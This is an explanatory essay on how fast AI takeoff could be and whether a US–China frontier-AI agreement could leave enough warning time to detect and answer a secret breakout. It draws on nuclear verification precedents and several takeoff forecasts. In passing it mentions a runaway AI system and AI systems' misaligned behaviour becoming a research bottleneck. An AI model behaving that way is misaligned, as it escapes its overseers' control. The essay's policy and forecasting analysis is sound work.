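# Takeoff speed and the warning time a US–China AI agreement needs

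## What is warning time, and why does an AI agreement need it?

In arms control, warning time is how long a state has between learning that its rival is breaking an agreement and being too late to undo the rival's gain. The state can use that time to rebuild its own forces, impose sanctions or threaten worse, so an agreement with little warning time is dangerous for whichever side keeps it. Diplomats and weapons scientists developed the idea for missiles and nuclear material, where they could estimate warning time fairly accurately.

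The same problem arises for artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and some people who fear what these systems could do want the two governments to limit or pause them together. Such an agreement would hold only if each government could discover a breach by the other and respond before the other's advantage became irreversible.

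Even if Washington believes that Beijing would prefer joint restraint to a race, it has to consider what happens if it is wrong. The mistake would do little harm if Washington found out within a month and had a year to react, but if it found out only after the race was over, even a small chance of being wrong may be too great a risk. Beijing has the same worry about Washington, and each knows that the other has it. A state with no wish to cheat may then start a secret programme as insurance, which is the breach its rival feared. Verification can give each side time to respond if its trust proves misplaced, though it cannot make either side trustworthy.

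### The timing condition

A *breakout* is when one side resumes or accelerates forbidden AI development to gain an advantage, either secretly or by openly leaving the agreement. Whether the other side can cope depends on three durations.

*Breakout time* runs from the start of the breakout to the point where the violator has a *decisive lead*, one so large that the other state can no longer catch up or protect its vital interests.

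*Detection delay* runs from the same start until the other government has a finding it believes. A satellite photograph or a defector's story usually starts an argument inside that government, and the delay continues until the argument is settled.

*Response delay* is the time from that finding until a countermeasure takes effect, including the time to decide. If the countermeasure is to resume one's own AI development, the delay lasts until a new model has been trained and is of some use, not just until someone orders the training to start.

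The condition for a safe agreement is then

detection delay + response delay < breakout time.

*Warning time* is breakout time minus detection delay, and it must exceed the response delay. The *response window* is breakout time minus response delay, and it ends at the last point when detecting the breakout still helps.

In a hypothetical case, a breakout would produce a decisive lead after 12 months. The rival needs 5 months to establish that the breakout is happening, which leaves 7 months of warning time. It needs 4 more months to put a countermeasure into effect, so the countermeasure takes effect after 9 months, with 3 months to spare. The response window is 8 months, so a discovery after the eighth month would come too late.

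If the breakout time falls to 6 months and both governments remain as slow as before, warning time drops by more than half, from 7 months to 1, because detection still takes 5 months. The countermeasure now arrives 3 months late, and the rival would have to detect the breakout within 2 months to respond in time. At a breakout time of 3 months, the response window is negative. Even if the rival learned of the breach on the day it began, its response would come a month late, so better inspection alone could not make the response arrive in time. The rival would need a countermeasure prepared in advance, or an agreement whose terms made breakout slower.

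This is why the speed of *takeoff* matters so much. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. It runs from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A faster takeoff shortens the breakout time, but inspectors and cabinets won't work any faster unless governments also find ways to use AI to speed up their own work.

The condition can hold on average and still fail in many cases. Suppose the breakout time is still 12 months and the response delay 4, but detection takes 3 months in half of all cases and 9 months in the other half. Detection and response then take 10 months on average, but 13 months in the slow cases, so half of all breakouts succeed. The real odds would probably be worse, since a violator who knows which route takes longest to detect will choose it. The condition also has to hold whichever state breaks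 out, and the numbers may differ because one state may be easier to watch or quicker to act than the other.

### The nuclear precedents

The classic account is Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control broadly, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. They analyzed cheating in terms of incentives, asking how much a violator could gain before the other side found out and reacted. On that view, no single standard of inspection suits every agreement, because the gain from cheating varies.

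Schelling made a related point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Deep cuts in missile forces can make an agreement more fragile, because the fewer missiles each side has, the fewer a cheater would need to hide to decide a war. A pause in AI development might be fragile in the same way if it stopped both sides just short of takeoff, where a small further step could bring a large advantage.

American officials turned this reasoning into a test for treaties. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known version to the Senate in 1988, in hearings on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. He testified that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. Under this test, small violations may go undetected, but significant ones must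 be found early enough to leave time for an effective response.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has put figures on the deadline. Its model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001 edition) defines a significant quantity as roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components for a weapon, and sets a timeliness goal for detection.

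| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as fresh oxides or other pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

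The goals follow the conversion times only loosely, and they are too slow for the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish its weapon components about three weeks before the one-month detection deadline. Detection would then come too late for any response to prevent breakout. The model agreement also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, and for weapons-ready metal it has to rely mainly on that deterrence.

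The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the breakout time, which here meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, and it sought terms that would raise it to at least a year for ten years or more. The text of the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, sets the physical limits that produce the one-year figure but does not include the figure itself, which was the American yardstick. Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, and could keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level.

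A year of breakout time made slow procedures tolerable. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious undeclared site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute and let them in. Critics attacked the delay, but it still left about eleven months to respond, minus the time inspectors had needed to become suspicious. Officials also had some extra time because, after producing enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have had to build one.

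The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment well past the limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, told Congress that the time Iran needed to produce one bomb's worth of material had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Inspectors can weigh a state's uranium and measure how enriched it is. A physicist can then calculate a breakout time from the stockpile and the number and type of centrifuges. Uranium at 20 percent has already had about nine-tenths of the work that weapons grade requires, so the remaining enrichment goes faster than newcomers might expect. This acceleration follows from known physics, and the calculation can account for it.

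Even the amount of material needed for a bomb is less settled than the IAEA's table suggests. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a technically advanced state could build a low-yield weapon with about 1 kg of plutonium, an eighth of the official figure. But they disputed only where the threshold lies on a scale that everybody accepts.

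AI has no such scale. Nobody knows how much progress beyond a rival would amount to a decisive lead, or whether the same amount would be decisive in every case. The closest equivalent to a material that inspectors can weigh is *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Inspectors could in principle count chips, but even a complete count would leave the breakout time uncertain, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Algorithms are also hard to remove once someone has discovered them. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 deal, but a state that handed over an algorithm could not be sure that no copy remained.

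Nuclear breakout also has a fixed end point, which a state reaches when it has enough metal or gas for a bomb, whatever other states do. AI breakout ends when the other state can no longer recover, which depends on that state's own chips, researchers, spies and weapons. Enforcement would differ too, because the great powers that policed Iran were far stronger than Iran, whereas the United States and China would be policing each other.

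The timing condition still holds, because it is only arithmetic, but estimates for AI don't warrant the confidence that went with the nuclear figures. Any estimate of how many months an AI breakout would take is either a forecast or an input that someone chose for a model.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and China have no agreement to limit frontier AI, so there is nothing for either to break out of. So far they have only a dialogue, which began recently.

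The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that the Geneva channel lapsed with the change of US administration, and that as of June 2026 the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

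Talks resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, when China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Both governments face that danger, and it is a much easier subject than restraint on each other.

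China's commerce ministry disclosed on 24 September that the first session had taken place that month as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council confirmed both the following day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the ChinaTechNews.com staff, quotes both texts. They differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

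Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session.

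The incident channel comes closest to providing warning, but its purpose, as Bessent described it on 10 November, is to let each side alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether it was operating (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

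Even when complete, the channel would carry only what a government chose to send. It could keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would do little to shorten the detection delay for a secret breakout, though it might save some days later, when one government had to raise its suspicions with the other.

Asia Society's analysis suggests that a government could also be slow to believe a finding, because in both countries the people best able to evaluate advanced models often lack authority, and the officials with authority lack the specialised skill. Few observers expect a treaty to force a solution soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls arms control for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society expects at least one to two years of work towards a looser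 set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures. These would begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse, and would cover self-improving AI systems only in the most optimistic scenario.

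## How fast could progress become once AI does the research?

The breakout time depends on how much faster AI would improve if AI systems did the research themselves. Nobody has seen that happen yet, so forecasters work from past progress in algorithms and surveys of researchers, and they have to guess at several important points.

The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of the things clever people do. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

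### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI systems improve. In the software loop, they improve algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply after a model's main training. In the chip technology loop, they take over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then run more and better AI. The chip production loop increases the number of chips, and also needs robots, which would mine the materials and build and run the factories.

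Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks but would need many months to print enough chips to matter. New factories take years to build. AI is also likely to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can study their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip engineering relies more on know-how that specialists pass to apprentices, and its experiments need physical equipment.

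A takeoff that uses only the software loop, on a fixed stock of chips, is called a *software intelligence explosion*. It could produce the shortest breakout times, because the violator would not have to wait for new chips.

The software loop is also the most likely of the three to stop accelerating. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that it would keep accelerating on its own at about 50 percent. They give about 75 percent for software and chip technology together and about 90 percent for all three loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. Their estimate for all three is so high because robots that can build more robots and factories double their output whenever they double in number, even without better technology. They think a software explosion would most likely begin in the United States, while China's industrial base would matter more in an explosion that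 needed all three loops. The two countries may therefore have different breakout times.

### The arithmetic of the software loop

Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. The software loop accelerates if the first effect outweighs the second.

Let S be the level of a company's AI software and E the total research effort that has gone into it. Suppose S is proportional to E^r. Each doubling of E then yields r doublings of S. To double S, the company has to multiply E by 2^(1/r), which is about 1.4 if r is 2, and 4 if r is one half.

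Once AI systems do all the research, the effort they supply each month is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Compare one doubling of S with the next. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort, and that effort arrives twice as fast. So it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

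The table covers ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good. The first doubling takes one month in every row, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
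| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 months | 53 months |

A modest difference in r thus separates a takeoff of a few months from one of more than four years. But the formula can't hold indefinitely when r is above 1. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half months. Real software must have some limit, so a usable model needs a ceiling on progress.

The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month, but in practice they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Davidson and Houlden, therefore adds a parameter p, where doubling the amount of parallel research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. Their median value for p is 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress only about 23 percent faster. Each doubling of software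 then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

With p at 0.3 and r held constant, the ten doublings take about 6.5 months at r = 2, 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 15 months at r = 0.7. Whether progress speeds up or slows down still depends only on r, but either change is much more gradual than the simple formula predicts.

### What Forethought put into its model

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought, a research organisation, starts when a company's AI can replace every human researcher. They suppose, for example, that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as able as the person and thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour immediately rises 900-fold. The company's stock of chips stays the same, and nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or consult a lawyer. A government racing to break out of an agreement might almost never pause for these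 reasons, but a normal company probably would.

The model has three main parameters besides p. One is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves on the day AI systems start doing the research. Five AI researchers who answered a survey estimated that overall progress would be about 5 times as fast when asked directly, and about 14 times as fast when asked about the separate sources of the gain. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress and more or better chips for the other half, so these answers imply that software alone would improve 10 or 28 times as fast. A standard economic formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

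The estimate also depends on how fast software improves before the speed-up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier paper by Eth and Davidson, looked at how quickly the computing needed for a given performance falls. For language models, one estimate had training efficiency doubling about every 8 months, and a rougher one had the cost of running a model halving about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson used 6 months for both. The later paper shortens this to 3 months, on the grounds that better software also makes models more capable, which is worth more than running more copies of the old ones. An eightfold speed-up would then shorten the first doubling to about 11 days.

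The second main parameter is r. Davidson and Houlden started with data from Epoch AI, a research institute, on programs that recognise images. There, each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They then made five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
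| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy discoveries run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's estimate is only slightly above 1, and the adjustments behind it each moved the figure by much more than that margin. They allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first. The estimate is too uncertain to settle even whether a software explosion would happen.

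The third is the distance to the limits of software. They guess that AI capable of replacing researchers would need about ten thousand times as much computing to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways learning could be better than the brain's: more data, better teaching, fewer physical constraints, and easier coordination between copies. Adding these up, they allow for training efficiency to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. At recent rates, AI progress from all sources would take 6 to 16 years to cover that distance. In the simulation, r shrinks steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there.

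### What came out

Because none of the inputs is known precisely, Davidson and Houlden used a Monte Carlo method, running the simulation many times with each input drawn at random from its range. They report the shares of runs in which AI advanced as far as it would in three or ten years at recent rates.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
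| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They ask readers to take at most one significant figure of these estimates seriously. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3.

Much of the one-year result follows directly from the assumed initial speed-up. Software accounts for half of recent progress, so it has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of overall progress in one, and twenty times as fast to deliver ten. If software kept its initial faster pace for the whole year, the range Davidson and Houlden chose for the speed-up would give a 60 percent chance of three years' progress and a 17 percent chance of ten. The full simulation gives almost the same chances, because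 the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other over a year.

The four-month figures are different because of acceleration. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21 percent, and ten years' progress would be impossible within the assumed range. The simulation, which includes acceleration, gives 41 and 12 percent. These short cases would do the most damage to an agreement, since few governments could detect and answer a breach in four months. Their probabilities depend heavily on the shaky estimate of r.

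Readers of the paper objected that its ranges are much narrower than the real uncertainty. One questioned its guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning would be worth a factor of 3 to 30, since nothing in physics seems to rule out 300 or 3 million. Davidson conceded that the limits were far more uncertain than his simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. When he multiplied the upper bound by a million, the chance of three years' progress in a year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than fifteen years' progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent.

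Others doubted that a single number can represent "software", since a faster model, a cheaper one and a more capable one are not interchangeable. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into the number of extra researchers, working in parallel, that would have the same effect. This conversion is least reliable for superhuman systems, because one much more capable researcher may be able to do things that no number of average researchers could. The first few months of their simulation are therefore more reliable than the rest.

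### Other takeoff forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) splits AI research into coding and *research taste*, meaning the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from them. It comes from the team, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, that earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own research. Takeoff in the model starts with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. It ends with superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

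The outcome in this model depends on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. A company whose AI already writes all its code is limited mainly by compute for experiments, so it can progress faster only by choosing better ones. In the median case, improvements in taste alone are not enough for an explosion, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. The old *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, but the doublings shorten at least that quickly in only 17 percent of the new simulations.

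Takeoff can still be quick in the median case because this model lets the company's compute grow, while Forethought's holds it fixed. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after the automated coder, and 43 percent that it arrives less than three years after. Lifland expects a somewhat faster takeoff than this, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

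Older forecasts used other starting points. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson modelled the step from AI that could readily do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that this step would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. His median estimate was that it would take three years. The report also gives his odds for AI research alone.

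| Forecast | Period covered | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* | From 20% to 100% of AI research automated | about 10% | about 30% |
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's parameters | From automated coder to superintelligence | 26% | 43% |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's own view | From automated coder to superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

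The rows measure different things. Davidson's period begins when people still do most of the research, so it includes years of partial automation that the other rows leave out. But it ends once AI can do all the research, which might be when the fastest part of a takeoff begins. For the other period, the model's median is above three years, and Lifland's own is between one and three.

The AI Futures Project revised its model in August 2026. The new version simulates the training of the leading AI system, because a discovery doesn't help until someone has trained a model that uses it. This change made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, which makes the forecast takeoff faster.

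A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, adjusted the new model's results by hand. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months for the step from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, to allow for unforeseen delays. He also drew a maximum length for this step at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for the automation of chip production. The adjustments are sensible, but they show how much the final forecast depends on judgement. Kokotajlo had already written in December 2025 that he didn't trust the model much on when takeoff would begin, and trusted it even less on takeoff itself.

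None of these takeoff lengths measures breakout time, because a violator might gain a decisive lead long before it reached superintelligence, or might begin its breakout well before its AI could do the coding.

### Why takeoff might be slow

Sceptics have a good argument that limited compute for experiments would slow progress. AI companies test ideas by training models, and with 900 times the cognitive labour, they still can't run 900 times as many tests on the same chips. Forethought accounts for this with a formula that gives labour and compute equal weight. In that formula, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns, so Forethought's 900-fold increase still makes progress about 15 times as fast. This assumes that careful thought can always replace some experiments. If it can't, the chips limit how fast progress can go, and further gains in intelligence would add little.

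There is little evidence on how much limited compute would slow AI research. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that they would progress only about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That suggests compute isn't a tight limit, but they were imagining a cut within the range they know, not a research staff hundreds of times larger. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the best models. Companies can't run many more of these than they used to, because frontier models have grown along with the supply of chips. If software has progressed quickly despite this, a shortage of large experiments may matter less than it seems.

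Training time is a harder limit on very short takeoffs. If each generation takes three months to train, a four-month explosion has time for one generation and part of another. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs as well as improve the models. In a variant of the later simulation, companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results barely change. But the variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter as fast as progress requires. The AI Futures forecasters modelled the leading training run itself and got a slower takeoff.

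Tasks that resist automation could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI finishes nine-tenths of a project instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their usual speed, the project goes at most ten times as fast. Research taste used to be the obvious candidate for that last tenth. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in the AI Futures Project's August update, put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste. That weakens the case for taste as a bottleneck, although the test covered only tasks with checkable answers, and judging an open-ended research direction is harder. Halstead also thinks that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI systems could become the bottleneck even while their narrow technical skill improves.

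The history of algorithms also gives some support to a slow view. Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms, most of them outside AI, which found that close to half had become almost no more efficient on large datasets over several decades. AI software has improved much faster, but nobody knows whether that will continue. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics of the software explosion, doubt that one would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms, or a little over three doublings. Forethought expects several tenfold gains.

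There is also less left to discover if AI has been helping for years before it takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a variant in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years. To reflect the earlier start date, they began the variant further from the limits of software and with a higher r. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, at 59 percent, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 percent. On their assumptions, then, gradual automation does not by itself make takeoff slow.

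The arguments for a slow takeoff give more reason to doubt an explosion within a few months than to doubt that progress would speed up. Training runs take time and companies can run only so many experiments, which makes it hard to develop many generations of AI in a few months. But a company facing both limits could still progress several times as fast as it does now.

### How much of the research AI already does

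The most direct evidence is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. In a September 2025 survey of Anthropic's staff, heavy users of the company's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25 with its Sonnet 4.5 model. In an April 2026 survey, the average answer was 4 with Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project, which cites both surveys, suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate the benefit. The surveys also used different kinds of average and may not have asked comparable groups, which makes the increase less certain.

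METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found a much smaller uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in its own study. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, which includes work that AI speeds up less than coding.

Even Greenblatt's figure of 1.7 times as much labour would speed up software progress by much less than 1.7 times. With Forethought's median parameters, progress would be about 17 percent faster if the extra labour works like a larger staff, or 30 percent faster if it works like a faster one. By these estimates, AI is already helping to improve AI, but people and new chips still account for most of the progress.

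The gap could close quickly if uplift keeps growing. Kokotajlo puts present coding uplift at 2, so the part that AI adds is 1. He expects that part to double every five months and thinks an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. If present uplift were only 1.2, the date would be the spring of 2029, and if it were 4, the autumn of 2027. That range of present uplift shifts the date by less than two years. Whether growth continues at this rate matters more, and there are only a few data points to go on.

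Other forecasts of the date differ more widely. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses fewer assumptions than the AI Futures Model. Its date is about four years later than Kokotajlo's estimate for automated coding, though for a more demanding milestone. It also points out a weakness in the original AI Futures Model, which extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Changing one parameter, for whether each doubling of that length is easier than the last, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

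The AI Futures Project accepted in August that task length was a poor basis for the forecast, and added estimates based on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs to all three and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. In an interview that July, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. Halstead is more cautious and puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 percent. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically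 feasible, with no government slowing it down.

Better data on uplift would narrow the range of dates when takeoff might start, but would reveal less about how fast it would then go. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence on takeoff speed within the next year, and that disputes about how to model it mattered more than the parameter values. American and Chinese negotiators would probably have to agree on terms before anyone could measure the takeoff they were trying to prevent.

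## When would a lead of a few months become irreversible?

Takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI would improve, but the breakout time also depends on how far ahead a violator has to get. In most of the software industry, a six-month lead matters little because the company behind soon releases something similar. Some people who expect a fast takeoff think that six months could settle the contest between the United States and China. For that to happen, the lead in time would have to become a gap in capability, and that gap would have to give one state power over the other. Fast progress would fairly easily create the gap. Turning it into power over the other state is much harder, because the leader would have to overcome its rival's nuclear forces or outgrow its economy.

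### From months of lead to a gap in capability

Suppose the two countries follow the same path and one is six months ahead. The gap between them is the progress the leader has made in the past six months. At the pace of recent years, that is half a year of progress. If research moves three times as fast, the same lead equals 1.5 years of progress at the old pace, and if it moves ten times as fast, the lead equals five years.

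| Lead | Gap at 3 times the old pace | Gap at 10 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years |

If AI progress keeps accelerating, the gap in capability between the leader and the follower widens even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between the cars grows as they speed up.

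Kokotajlo wrote the review to correct his own *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), in which he assumed a gradual takeoff like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He imagined a leading project that kept its discoveries secret and was six months ahead midway through. He equated that lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, although his own multipliers give only 5 to 50.

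More seriously, he confused two kinds of lead, the stock of discoveries that only the leader has and the time the rival would need to make them. If everybody speeds up tenfold, the rival can make the same discoveries in a tenth of the time. If the leader starts with six months' worth of secret discoveries and shares everything it finds afterwards, its lead shrinks to 18 days. To stay six months ahead, it would need ten times as many secret discoveries.

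The same acceleration can widen a lead or almost erase it, depending on how much of the leader's progress also reaches the rival. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the leader makes a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. Because the public research speeds up both sides, the lead, measured in time, shrinks greatly.

A breakout from a working pause would be different because neither side would get much help from public research, since the compliant state has stopped and a secret violator publishes nothing. The violator progresses more slowly without other people's discoveries, but everything it finds adds to its lead, which grows by a month every month until the other side resumes. If detection and response together take nine months, a violator working at three times the old pace makes progress that would once have taken 27 months. At ten times the old pace,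 it makes seven and a half years' worth. A rival that then resumes with equal resources and copies nothing stays nine months behind.

### How a rival could catch up

Copying limits how far the rival can fall behind. If every advance reaches the rival within two months, through publication, gossip or theft, the gap can't exceed the progress the leader makes in two months. At three times the old pace, that progress equals what used to take six months. At ten times, it equals what used to take 20 months.

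Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still made its first bomb four years after the United States. He expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. A commenter in an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no person would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the research staff. But somebody would still have to run the data centre, and a thief who copied the model wouldn't need to understand the research behind it.

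Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China could keep stealing American models deep into a takeoff, the United States might never gain a large lead. But he adds that China has less compute, so it might not keep up even with the same models. A country with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so it would start falling behind again immediately after a theft. If AI progress were ten times as fast as before the takeoff, a stolen model would become as outdated in one month as it would previously have in ten.

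The leader also meets the obstacles first. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which better software quickly matches the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute, then progress slows until better chips arrive. A rival nine months behind would reach the same obstacle nine months later, with the leader only a little beyond it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) likewise describes one possible result of building human-level AI, in which bottlenecks are severe and competitors soon catch up.

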